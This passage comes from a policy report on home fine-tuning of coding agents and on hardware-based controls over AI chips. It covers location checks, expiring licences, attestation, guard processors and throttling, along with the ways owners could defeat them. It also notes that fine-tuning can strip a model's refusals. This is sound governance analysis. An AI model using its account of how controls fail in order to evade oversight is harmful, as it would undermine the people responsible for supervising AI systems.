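Step 4, which was meant to remove bad examples, made little difference. Student models learned as much from attempts that shared no lines with the first change as from attempts that matched it perfectly. Shen and colleagues suggest that even a failed attempt can teach useful skills, such as turning an intention into an edit.

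The method also works for a single project. After training on 8,000 transcripts about one program, at a cost of $1,300, the student solved 52.2% of the Django tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while its teacher solved 51.2%. The student was slightly ahead on Sympy but behind on Sphinx, with 37.1% to the teacher's 43.5%. These differences are mostly within the noise, but the student has 32 billion parameters and the teacher has 110 billion, so matching the teacher is useful to someone with a small machine.

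Repeating this on an RTX 5090 would be hard. Shen and colleagues trained on their data three times, with examples of up to 32,768 tokens. If all 8,000 examples were that long, training would take about 15 days at the speed assumed above. The bigger problem is that the card can hold only about 13,000 tokens per example, and most of the transcripts Shen and colleagues generated for single projects were longer than even 32,768. Cutting off the end of a transcript removes the part in which the agent tests and finishes its work.

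Current models also leave less room for improvement. In PrismML's tests, Qwen3.8-27B already scores 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, far above SERA's best result. A user who wants a better general agent will probably gain more by downloading the next model than by fine-tuning the current one. Fine-tuning makes more sense for teaching a model about private code or an unusual set of tools.

### Reinforcement learning

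Reinforcement learning needs no teacher. The model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. In a common method called GRPO, the score of an attempt counts relative to the others at the same task:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose an agent tries to fix a bug eight times, and two attempts pass the tests and earn a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failed one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

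This makes reinforcement learning hard to use with weak models. Shen and colleagues list an 8-billion-parameter agent trained with reinforcement learning at 9.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while their own supervised fine-tune of the same base model reached 31.7%. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench tasks with one or a few data-centre chips. The training first collapsed, and after Verma stabilized it, the model still didn't learn to solve the tasks. Verma then switched to having the model learn from a stronger one.

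LoRA's small capacity is no obstacle in reinforcement learning, because learning whether an attempt succeeded provides only about one bit of information. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on maths problems even at rank 1. One experiment used 320,000 attempts, which could provide at most about 320,000 bits, while the matrices LoRA added had 3 million parameters.

The main cost is time. Training, like prefill, processes all the tokens of an attempt together, but first the model has to write them and wait for its tools. Consider a short agent task that fits on an RTX 5090, with a 3,000-token prompt and ten turns of 1,000 tokens each, half of them written by the model:

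| Part of one attempt | Time |
|---|---|
| Writing 5,000 tokens at 80 per second | 62 seconds |
| Running ten tools for 5 seconds each | 50 seconds |
| Training on all 13,000 tokens | 21 seconds |

About 84% of the time goes to writing and waiting. A run with eight attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would take 12 days. Running several attempts at once would shorten it considerably, if their histories fit in memory. However, *QeRL* reports that QLoRA's storage format makes writing 1.5 to 2 times slower.

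*QeRL* avoids this slowdown by storing the frozen weights in NVFP4. It trained 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as 16-bit LoRA and could train a 32-billion-parameter model on a single 80 GB H100. Training raised that model's average score on four maths tests from 39.7% to 45.6%, compared with 46.2% for full fine-tuning. However, the researchers used a single H100 only to measure speed, and used eight to train the models they scored. The method may also work well on recent gaming cards, but it was tested on maths problems, which involve no tools or waiting.

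Unsloth says that reinforcement learning for Qwen3.8-27B fits on a 24 GB card. That is plausible for short tasks, since it needs a similar amount of memory to supervised training, but it doesn't mean that a home user can improve the model's work on hour-long tasks this way.

### Other limits

Mixture-of-experts models save less memory in training than one might hope because, as in inference, all the experts must be in memory. Unsloth's guide to the older Qwen3.5 models, *Qwen3.5ファインチューニングガイド*, gives 74 GB for 16-bit LoRA on the 35-billion-parameter version. Reinforcement learning is also less stable with these models. Verma describes runs in which the choice of experts broke down and needed special methods to fix.

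Good transcripts take a lot of compute to produce at home. SERA's main teacher model runs on eight H100 chips, or two with quantization. If Qwen3.8-27B were the teacher instead and took five minutes per transcript on an RTX 5090, producing 8,000 transcripts would take four weeks, longer than the training itself. To preserve the model's ability to reason, Unsloth recommends that at least 75% of the training examples include reasoning.

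Testing the fine-tuned model can also take longer than training it. Shen and colleagues average each score over three runs because agents' results vary so much. At five minutes per task, an RTX 5090 would take about 42 hours to run the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, and three runs before training and three after would take about ten days. A smaller test is quicker but can mislead. Verma's ranking based on 36 samples changed when the test grew to 500.

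The added matrices in the example take up about 220 MB, so one person can train them and others can download them instead of training their own. The training could also happen on a rented H100, which at 40% of its peak would finish the 50-million-token run in about six hours, for roughly $12 at SERA's average cost per chip per day. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's trained refusals, and people can share the resulting models in the same way.

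## How hardware-based enforcement would work

People can run or fine-tune a model at home without anyone's permission. Hardware-based enforcement would change this by using a chip's circuits or firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls the chip) to report, limit or block certain computations.

Most proposals concern data-centre chips such as NVIDIA's H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It draws heavily on two 2024 reports, one by Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND and one by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. The deployable mechanisms are mostly things officials and companies already do, such as restricting exports, inspecting data centres and closing a cloud customer's account. Controls inside the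 chip are generally less mature.

### Timing a signal to find a chip

A location check measures how quickly a chip answers a message:

1. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which shows that the right chip answered, and notes how long the round trip took.
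4. The time limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light.

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore sends a chip a request and gets an answer after 4 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip is at most 600 km away. It can't be in Beijing, about 4,500 km away, because an answer from there would take at least 30 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer.

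Using several landmarks narrows the area, but Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the accuracy is about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always Malaysia from Singapore, which are about a kilometre apart at their closest.

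Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a few dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The H100 already has a protected area that could hold the key and sign the answers.

The location check fails if the key leaves the chip, because it only establishes where the key is. It also gives no result if the chip doesn't respond. A regulator could then send an inspector, or the chip could disable itself until someone verifies its location, which Brass and Aarne call region locking. Even a perfect location check would not show what the chip is computing.

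### Licences that run out

Under a licensing scheme, a chip works at full speed only while it holds a valid licence. These schemes usually depend on metering, which means the chip counts the operations it performs. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power use, and the RAND report suggests adding a limit set by the licence. Ansari considers this the cheapest form of metering but also the weakest, because NVIDIA designed the counters for debugging and firmware can access them.

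A sturdier design by Petrie spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which can stop a piece of essential circuitry. At 40,000 transistors per block, the blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects each block would need more than 40,000 to include protection against physical attacks.

Suppose a cloud company owns an H100, which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits, and uses 40% of that on average. One licence cycle might go like this:

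1. The chip generates a random number. The company sends it to the licensing authority with the chip's identity and a request for another month of use.
2. The authority looks up the chip in a register. It checks that the company still owns the chip and that the latest location check was satisfactory.
3. The authority signs a licence. This contains the chip's identity, the random number, a budget of 10²¹ operations and an expiry date 30 days away.
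4. The chip checks the signature using a public key that its manufacturer stored in it permanently. It also checks that the random number matches, so that nobody can use an old licence twice.
5. The chip starts work and subtracts each operation from the budget. At 40% of its peak speed, it would use up the budget in about 29 days.
6. The company requests the next licence before then. If the authority refuses, the chip keeps working until the budget or the date runs out.
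7. Without a new licence, the chip slows down or stops. In a RAND proposal called offline licensing, it falls to 1% of its computing performance. In Petrie's design, the security blocks shut off their circuits and the chip no longer works.

The chip doesn't need an internet connection during the month. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) explains that the chip can check the signature, budget and expiry date by itself. But someone has to deliver each new licence. An expiry date also works only if the chip has a clock that its owner cannot reset, while a budget needs only a protected counter.

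The fallback to 1% might not stop a single agent. If it limited only arithmetic, an H100 could still perform 10¹³ operations per second. That is enough for Qwen3.8-27B to write up to 185 tokens per second, which is plenty for one agent. But a cloud service with hundreds of users would become almost useless, and the six-hour fine-tuning run from the previous section would take at least nine days. To stop a single agent, the licence would have to restrict memory access too.

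Chandra and colleagues want to use licences to govern individual agents. In each licence period, people who benefit from an agent and people it harms would contribute a special currency for or against it, and the result would set the agent's computing budget, up to a fixed safety limit. The formula adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total, so many small contributions count for more than one large one. Five supporters who give 4 units each would have a combined weight of 100, while one objector who gives 36 units would have a weight of 36. The proposal excludes agents that could do catastrophic or irreversible harm, so it would not replace a ban on the most dangerous ones.

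### Signed statements about software

Attestation begins when the chip starts up. The H100 checks that its firmware carries a valid signature and computes a short fingerprint of the firmware. It then signs a report containing the fingerprint, using a key that NVIDIA fused into the chip at the factory. Someone else can compare the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. Cloud customers already use this to check that a rented chip is in a secure state before they send it private data.

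For regulation, the report would have to cover what the chip computes as well as its firmware. A developer could then prove that it ran a certain safety test, or that a training run stayed under a legal limit, without revealing the model. Ansari says this still needs research. One obstacle is that, in 2025, the attestation features of AI chips did not yet cover many chips working together, as large training runs require, though NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation would.

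A fingerprint identifies only an exact copy of a file. Fine-tuning a model changes its weights and therefore its fingerprint, so a list of approved models would be much easier to enforce than a list of banned ones.

Autonomy is even harder to attest to. An AI chip performs the same multiplications whether a person or a harness reads the model's output, and the harness normally runs on the computer's main processor. A report from the AI chip alone therefore cannot show whether the model is being used as a chatbot or an agent.

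A cloud company can guess what a customer is doing from measurements such as power use and network traffic, instead of asking for a signed statement. Ansari cites classifiers that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But if 100 out of 10,000 jobs were training runs and the classifier got 5% of each group wrong, it would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested how well such classifiers work when users try to disguise their jobs.

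### A guard processor next to the AI chip

The most ambitious design, flexHEG, combines metering, licensing and attestation. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues describe it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a report for ARIA, a British government research agency. The design puts a second processor, the guarantee processor, in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. All instructions and data going to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, so it can count operations, record fingerprints of training data and block work that breaks a rule. If someone opens the enclosure, the guarantee processor erases its keys and can permanently disable the AI chip.

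Because the rules are software, a regulator could update them without replacing the hardware. But everything depends on one processor, and passing all data through it could slow the chip by an amount nobody has measured. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers adding the parts to existing machines or changing only the firmware. These versions would be quicker to introduce, but a firmware-only version would lack the sealed enclosure.

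Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to have weaker security and simpler rules. They say strong physical protection could take several years.

### Limits on linking chips

Training a large model usually requires many chips to exchange data constantly. The CNAS report discusses a proposal to allow fast connections only within an approved group of chips and to limit each chip to less than 1 GB/s outside that group. In RAND's version, called Fixed Set, each chip would check which other chips it is connected to and pass data at full speed only to approved ones.

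For a model with 10 billion parameters, a set of updates with one 16-bit number per parameter is 20 GB. The H100's fast links, at about 900 GB/s, can send that in 0.02 seconds, while a link limited to 1 GB/s needs 20 seconds. Conventional training makes such an exchange at every step, often every few seconds, so the limit would slow it drastically.

But newer training methods exchange data much less often. INTELLECT-1, a model of this size, was trained on machines across several continents that synchronized once every 38 minutes. A 20-second exchange would take less than 1% of that time. These methods may not work as well for the largest models, but they make the limit look less useful than it did a few years ago.

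The limit would restrict inference even less. In the earlier example, four linked Macs ran a trillion-parameter model at up to 39 tokens per second over an ordinary Ethernet cable carrying about 0.3 GB/s. A bandwidth limit therefore targets training and is not a promising way to restrict agents.

### Slowing a chip while it works

Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose a control aimed directly at inference. Their chip would normally run at full speed and slow down only when triggered, for example because an AI model was behaving dangerously. The throttle acts on the chip's fast memory, especially the L2 cache, which all the processing units share.

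The settings affect the two phases of inference differently. Reducing the L2 cache to an eighth of its size cut prefill performance by 80%, so the same work took five times as long, but hardly affected decoding. Making the cache eight times slower to respond cut decoding performance by 80% and left prefill almost unchanged.

Slowing decoding affects an agent more than slowing prefill. In the earlier example of a 40-turn task, Qwen3.8-27B spent about 4.4 of its 4.7 minutes decoding. If the same percentages applied there, slower decoding would lengthen the task to about 22 minutes, and slower prefill to only about 6. Chips could also use several of these controls at once.

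The controls are simple to build because they adapt circuits that chip designers know well. Ma and Forzani estimate that they would need fewer than about 10,000 extra flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. After a trigger, performance settled at its new level within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond. But these results come from a simulation of an NVIDIA A100, an older data-centre chip, and nobody has built a chip with the controls.

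The harder problem is deciding when to slow the chip down. Ma and Forzani suggest either a detector on the chip, which would require a better understanding of what happens inside AI models, or a signed command sent to the chip by a trusted authority, which works only if the command arrives. They leave detection to other researchers and assume that neither the model nor a person can alter the hardware. Even if everything works, an agent running at a fifth of its normal speed can still finish a harmful task, so the delay helps only if someone uses it to investigate.

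### What these controls depend on

Nearly all of these controls need the same foundations:

- a secret key in the chip that its owner cannot read or copy
- firmware that the owner cannot replace with an unapproved version
- resistance to physical tampering
- an authority that issues and revokes permissions and keeps its own keys safe
- a register of which chips exist, who holds them and where

A fixed limit built in at the factory could do without the authority, but then nobody could adjust it when circumstances changed.

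The H100 already has a protected key and signed firmware. However, the RAND report warns that NVIDIA designed these features for sharing chips between cloud customers, and that they don't protect the chip's operation from physical attack. Unlike most cloud customers, the owner of a chip has physical access to it and can open it up.

How much protection a chip needs depends on who might attack it. Ansari expects companies that want to avoid fees or paperwork to look mostly for software weaknesses, which existing techniques can largely address. Well-funded criminal groups could also attack some chips physically. States have the laboratories to take a chip apart, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. The greater danger is that a state secretly alters the design or the manufacturing process.

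Ansari therefore argues that tampering need not be impossible, as long as it costs more than complying or leaves evidence that an inspector can find. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear material in a similar way. This standard is sensible for a data centre that inspectors can visit, but it depends on somebody examining the chip.

A register is the easiest part to start, because fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023 and each could record its output. Adding chips that companies have already sold is much harder. According to Ansari, the CNAS report estimates that developing the hardware mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If a company started in December 2026, enough would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

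### What exists today

| Mechanism | In products | Only proposed or simulated | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | NVIDIA software that uses signal delays | Region locking; stronger hardware protection | Near-term for software, requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |
| Metering | Ordinary performance counters | Counters that the owner cannot alter | Requires R&D |
| Licences | Paid features on some Intel processors | Licences that an AI chip must renew | Requires R&D |
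| Attestation | Signed reports on firmware and security settings | Proof of what a training run did | Near-term for existing features, requires R&D for regulation |
| Interconnect limits | Fast links within groups of chips | Blocking fast links to unapproved chips | Speculative on the chip, near-term for limits on cluster size |
| Throttling of AI work | Ordinary clock-speed controls | Selective slowing through the memory system | Not included |

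Ansari uses "requires R&D" for a mechanism that is plausible but has no working prototype. Chandra and colleagues are more optimistic and write that offline licensing, flexHEG and workload attestation are now at the prototype stage. Ansari's review is probably the better guide because it is more detailed and cites a separate assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. Intel On Demand shows that a company can sell a chip and control some of its features afterwards, but Intel designed it to sell upgrades, not to resist a hostile owner.

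### NVIDIA's location software and the Chip Security Act

Location verification is the most advanced of these mechanisms because the United States wants to stop smugglers from taking AI chips to China. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, NVIDIA said on November 30, 2026, that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. NVIDIA introduced the free program in 2025 and says it monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips. The company will also keep checking some customers' sites in person.

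NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software combines server data with communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It also checks the chips' integrity cryptographically. NVIDIA has not said when the tracking requirement will start, according to Voltgrid News. The company has announced a way to detect diversion, but not a way to stop a diverted chip from working.

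The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of checking. Eight House members from both parties introduced it in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Republican Bill Huizenga leads the bill with Democrat Bill Foster, and FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it, lists a Senate version led by Republican Tom Cotton. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

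By December 4, 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on December 3 Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes that this was the first time Scott had signalled support for the chip bills.

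The June version of *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) gives the Commerce Department one year to require a security mechanism for covered chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether anyone has diverted the chips. It can be a location check using landmark servers, regular inspections, or statements from a trustworthy company. The department could also keep a record of each chip's location and user, and could require stronger mechanisms later. The final text may differ.

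The acceptable mechanisms vary a lot in strength. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, points out that the committee's version calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. The criticism is fair because an inspection the owner can predict is weak evidence of where the chips are the rest of the time. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long.

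The objection that chip tracking is infeasible has become weaker. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm his account. Still, less than three weeks later, the company announced its own location requirement.

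### The dispute over shut-off controls

NVIDIA's objection to controls that can disable a chip is more serious. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that chips should have no kill switches or back doors, mainly because hackers and hostile states could exploit them and because they would damage trust in American technology.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act can reply that it doesn't require a kill switch. The June version says that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. But it doesn't explicitly forbid the department from requiring them under other powers. Supporters also argue that tracking could help chip companies. The original bill, published by Rep. Huizenga's office as the *Chip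 Security Act* (2025), suggests that better detection of smuggling would allow more flexible export rules and larger shipments to partner countries.

This answers the objection to the bill but not the one to licences. Petrie and colleagues propose that a licence should need approval from several governments, or a majority of them, so that no single country could disable everyone's chips. Ansari notes that nobody has built such a system or settled what should happen if a government fails to respond. Ma and Forzani share part of NVIDIA's concern. They describe a full shutdown as disruptive and a single point of failure, so they prefer gradual slowing.

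The danger of a shut-off would depend on its design. If chips shut off on a remote command, someone who stole the authority's key could disable them all at once. If chips shut off when their licences ran out, a stolen key would mainly let the thief approve chips that should have been refused, but a long failure at the authority could halt every chip that needed renewal. Longer licences would make such a failure less harmful, but they would also let a smuggled chip work for longer, up to 30 days in the example above and up to a year if the authority renewed licences annually.

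## Whether these controls can reach a machine its user owns

The controls described above rely on the government being able to identify a chip's owner and inspect the data centre that houses it. The government can do neither for a home computer, but controls on the model or the provider are even less likely to reach one.

In the September 2026 review of inference-time controls, Ansari treats local use as a limit on what those controls cover. Fine-tuning can remove limits that a developer trained into a model. Limits in the harness survive fine-tuning unless the same person also controls the harness, and limits at the provider, such as closing an account, survive unless that person also controls the platform. Someone who runs an agent at home controls the model, the harness and the platform, so they can remove all of these limits.

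Ansari concludes that when a model runs on a consumer machine with no network supervisor, the fallback is control over the processor. But running a model is inference, and in the April paper on hardware, Ansari found that most hardware mechanisms target training and that nobody had produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference.

This gap is hard to close because people already own hundreds of millions of personal machines, several companies make processors that can run a model, the machines work offline, their owners can open them, and AI uses much the same arithmetic as games and scientific software.

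### The machines people already have

Peddie (2026), in *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter*, counts 72.8 million graphics processors for PCs in the third quarter of 2026, including those built into ordinary processors. Data centres received 3.75 million in the same quarter, so a chip register that also covered PCs would have to list about twenty times as many chips.

Separate graphics cards are a smaller group. In *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*, Peddie (2026) reports shipments of 11.2 million for the quarter and 44.8 million for 2025. In *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, Peddie forecasts that 193 million cards will be in use by 2030. Nine months earlier, in *Global add-in board market*, Peddie (2025) had forecast 152 million by 2029, so these totals are rough.

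Most of these cards have too little memory for a 4-bit Qwen3.8-27B. The games store Steam surveys its users' computers every month, and HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026) lists four memory sizes from the November survey:

| Graphics memory | Share of surveyed machines | Example of an agent model that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 35.0% | PrismML's 5.9 GB model, with perhaps 30,000 tokens of history |
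| 12 GB | 20.8% | The same model, with a much longer history |
| 16 GB | 17.1% | gpt-oss-20b |
| 24 GB | 2.3% | 4-bit Qwen3.8-27B |

The survey is better evidence of rough proportions than of exact shares. Only four months earlier, HotHardware reported shares of 25.9% for 16 GB cards and 25.3% for 8 GB cards, and doubted that gamers had bought so many large cards. Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*, thinks the swings in November look like a sampling error or a change in detection. Valve, which runs Steam, admitted in February that it had misreported the memory of some cards, according to Tom's Hardware.

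Even 2.3% of the 132 million monthly users Valve reported for 2021 would be about 3 million people with a 24 GB card.

None of these machines has a tamper-resistant meter, a guard processor or a selective throttle, and no law can add these circuits to chips already sold. A manufacturer could release firmware or drivers that use the counters already in the chip, but the owner can decline the update. A government could buy back old cards, but 150 million cards at $300 each would cost $45 billion, and the owners who most wanted an uncontrolled agent would be the least likely to sell.

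### How long the old machines would last

The remaining option is to require the control in new machines and wait. If people replace machines evenly, the result is:

share of old machines left = 1 − years since the mandate ÷ lifetime in years

If machines last eight years, half of the old ones would still be in use four years after the mandate takes effect, and a quarter after six. The mandate could not take effect until controlled machines had been developed. With the development times given earlier, the first would go on sale between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and half of the old machines would still be in use four years after that.

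Eight years may be too long a lifetime to assume for a typical graphics card. Peddie's forecast of 193 million cards in use, with sales of about 40 million a year, implies that a card lasts just under five years. But some cards stay in use longer. The GTX 1650, a cheap card from 2019, was still among the five most common on Steam in December 2025, according to PCGamesN's *AMD GPUs fight back*. The RTX 2080 Ti, which can run a compressed Qwen3.8-27B, dates from 2018.

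Manufacturers can also re-release old designs. tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) explains that the RTX 3060, first sold in 2021, led the July survey partly because NVIDIA re-released it this year. A mandate that covered only new designs, rather than all new sales, would miss such cards.

While old machines wear out, the models they can run keep improving. Suppose an agent needs a 24 GB card on the day of the mandate, and the memory needed for the same ability halves every year. This is a much slower decline than Puri estimated from tests that didn't involve agents. The table starts with 100 graphics cards in the proportions of the November survey and shows how many cards without the control would still be in use and able to run an equally capable agent.

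| Years after the mandate | Cards last 5 years | Cards last 8 years | Cards last 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 32 | 35 | 37 |
| 2 | 45 | 56 | 63 |
| 4 | 15 | 38 | 50 |
| 6 | 0 | 19 | 38 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

In the eight-year case, the number of uncontrolled cards that can run the agent rises from 2 to 56 after two years and then falls, but after six years it is still about eight times its starting value. If the memory requirement halves only every two years, the number after two years is 30 instead of 56, but the results are the same from the fourth year on.

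This crude example assumes that large and small cards wear out equally fast and that models can keep shrinking at this rate, which they may not. But under any reasonable assumptions, a mandate would probably do little about today's agents and more about future ones that need more memory than old cards have.

Windows 11 is an example of slow turnover in personal computers. Microsoft released it in 2021 and officially requires a security chip that many older PCs lack. Its share on Steam was 65.59% in November 2025, according to Valve (2025), and 73.17% a year later. By then, about 20% of surveyed machines still used an older version of Windows, although the upgrade was free and Microsoft had ended ordinary support for Windows 10 more than a year before. Some of those owners could have upgraded and chose not to, but people would have even less reason to hurry to get a computer whose controls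 limit what it can do.

### Other makers and ordinary processors

NVIDIA's location software covers only NVIDIA's chips. Judd reports that NVIDIA accounted for 72.3% of the graphics processors in the November survey, AMD for 19.2% and Intel for 8%. Apple also makes its own. A control on one company's products would mostly lead buyers to switch to another company's.

A rule for all graphics processors would still leave out ordinary processors, which can run a mixture-of-experts model by themselves. HardverFokusz.hu reports that 37.38% of machines in the survey have 32 GB of ordinary memory, enough for a 4-bit version of Qwen's 35-billion-parameter model and a moderate history. A desktop processor that managed a trillion operations per second would read about 170 tokens per second with this model. If it wrote about 26 tokens per second, half the limit set by its memory, the agent would finish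 the 40-turn task from earlier in about 22 minutes, compared with 9 on an RTX 5060 Ti.

To close this route, the control would have to be in every processor powerful enough to run a useful model, including those in office laptops. Blocking special AI instructions would not be enough, because ordinary multiplication does the same job more slowly. The control would also have to cover processor makers in countries that had not agreed to it. Ansari notes that as of 2023 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced processors, but that China is investing heavily to end its dependence on them. Assessments of China's progress range from "generations behind" in key areas to near parity with recent Western designs.

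### A computer that never connects

Location checks, remote commands and reports all fail on a machine that is offline. It is suspicious when a data-centre chip stops responding, and an inspector can follow up, but a laptop may be offline only because its owner is on a plane.

Time-limited licences would still work offline, but the owner would need a way to load new ones, for example from a memory stick. If 193 million cards each needed a new licence every month, the authority would issue about 75 per second, which an ordinary web service could handle.

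Mistakes would be more of a problem on personal computers than in data centres, because a household has no staff to sort out a failed licence. If one renewal in a thousand failed, 193,000 people a month would have a graphics card that didn't work properly. Some of them would be in places with no internet connection, or in laboratories that keep sensitive data off the network.

A check on the software's signature avoids most of this, since the processor can do it alone. But without updates, the check can't reflect a ban the authority issued last week. It can only block all software that isn't on an approved list, which is a much larger restriction.

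### A chip in its owner's hands

Ansari's standard is that tampering should leave evidence, but an inspector has to look for that evidence, so the standard fails for home computers unless governments want to inspect them. Governments could require repair shops to report broken seals, but an owner who had tampered with a machine would probably not take it in for repair.

It is also harder to make tampering more burdensome than complying. Someone who wants a private agent needs to defeat the control on only one machine, and if the weakness is in software, the first person to find it can share it with everyone who owns the same model of machine. According to Ansari, well-equipped criminals can attack small security circuits with commercially available tools.

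Existing security features have a poor record under such conditions. Ansari lists repeated flaws in SGX, Intel's system for protecting programs from the computer they run on, and cites recent work that found continuing design flaws in similar systems for small devices. The RAND report says hardware controls need more research before they can stay secure in an adversary's possession.

A stronger design would seal the processor and its memory in an enclosure that destroys its keys if someone opens it, as flexHEG does. On consumer machines this would add cost and make repairs harder, and dropping the machine could set off a false alarm that ruins it. The enclosure would also have to withstand attacks for the whole life of the machine, because the maker can't easily recall millions of chips to fix a flaw in their circuits.

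### The same arithmetic as a game

A meter that counts operations cannot pick out an agent on a gaming card, because any limit high enough for an evening of gaming would also allow a busy agent. An RTX 5090 generating 80 tokens per second with Qwen3.8-27B performs about 4.3 trillion operations per second, or 2% of its peak 16-bit rate. The whole 40-turn task takes about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations. A game that used a fifth of the card's peak rate for an hour would perform as many operations as about 30 such tasks.

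The type of operation helps a little in identifying AI work. Ansari mentions that the share of multiply-and-add instructions can be a sign of it. But these instructions are also common in physics simulations. Many games now use small neural networks to sharpen the picture or create extra frames, and video calls use them to blur the background. Classifiers for data centres can also use network traffic and power use across many chips, which a single PC doesn't provide.

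Selective throttling has the same weakness, because something else must first decide that an unwanted agent is running.

The control would therefore have to identify the software or the model file instead of the arithmetic. A processor could be designed to run large neural networks at full speed only if an approved company had signed them. The processor would also have to approve the harness, since the same signed model can answer questions or work as an agent. Someone can also write a neural network's multiplications as an ordinary graphics or scientific program, so the processor would have to examine those programs too, or run them slowly.

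### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

NVIDIA has already tried to slow down one kind of work on gaming cards. In February 2021, when miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many cards that gamers could hardly find one, it released the RTX 3060 with software that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved the mining speed. NVIDIA said a secure check between the driver, the chip and its firmware would stop people from removing the limit.

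Within about three weeks, NVIDIA itself published a test driver that accidentally left out the limit. In May it began selling several cards with a new version of the limiter. By August, a mining program could recover about 70% of full speed on those cards, and in May 2022 another program recovered all of it. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and NVIDIA removed the limiter from its drivers soon after.

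The new version therefore worked fully for about three months and partly for about a year. This shows that a maker can, for a while, detect one workload on a consumer card and slow it down without obviously harming games, but that a single mistake by the maker can undo the control.

Ethereum mining was in one way an easier target than AI, because every miner repeated essentially the same calculation, while language models differ in design and use the same arithmetic as many other programs. But miners had an unusually strong motive to break the limit, because doing so immediately earned them money. NVIDIA also had no legal duty to keep the limiter working, and a company facing large fines might have built something stronger.

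Halving the speed could make mining unprofitable, but it would barely inconvenience someone running an agent. The five-minute task on an RTX 5090 would take about ten minutes.

### Consoles and phones

Game consoles and phones are the clearest evidence that vendors can control devices in people's homes. Apple said in January 2021 that people were using more than a billion iPhones, which normally run only software that Apple has approved. Nintendo has sold more than 150 million Switch consoles with similar restrictions. People have broken the protection on many such devices, but most owners never try.

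The Switch also shows that a single flaw can affect millions of machines. In 2018, researchers published a weakness in the permanent start-up code of the console's processor. Nintendo could not fix it with an update, so the more than 14 million consoles already sold kept the flaw. Later consoles had a changed chip. Nintendo still sold far more consoles after the weakness was published than before, and most owners went on buying games normally.

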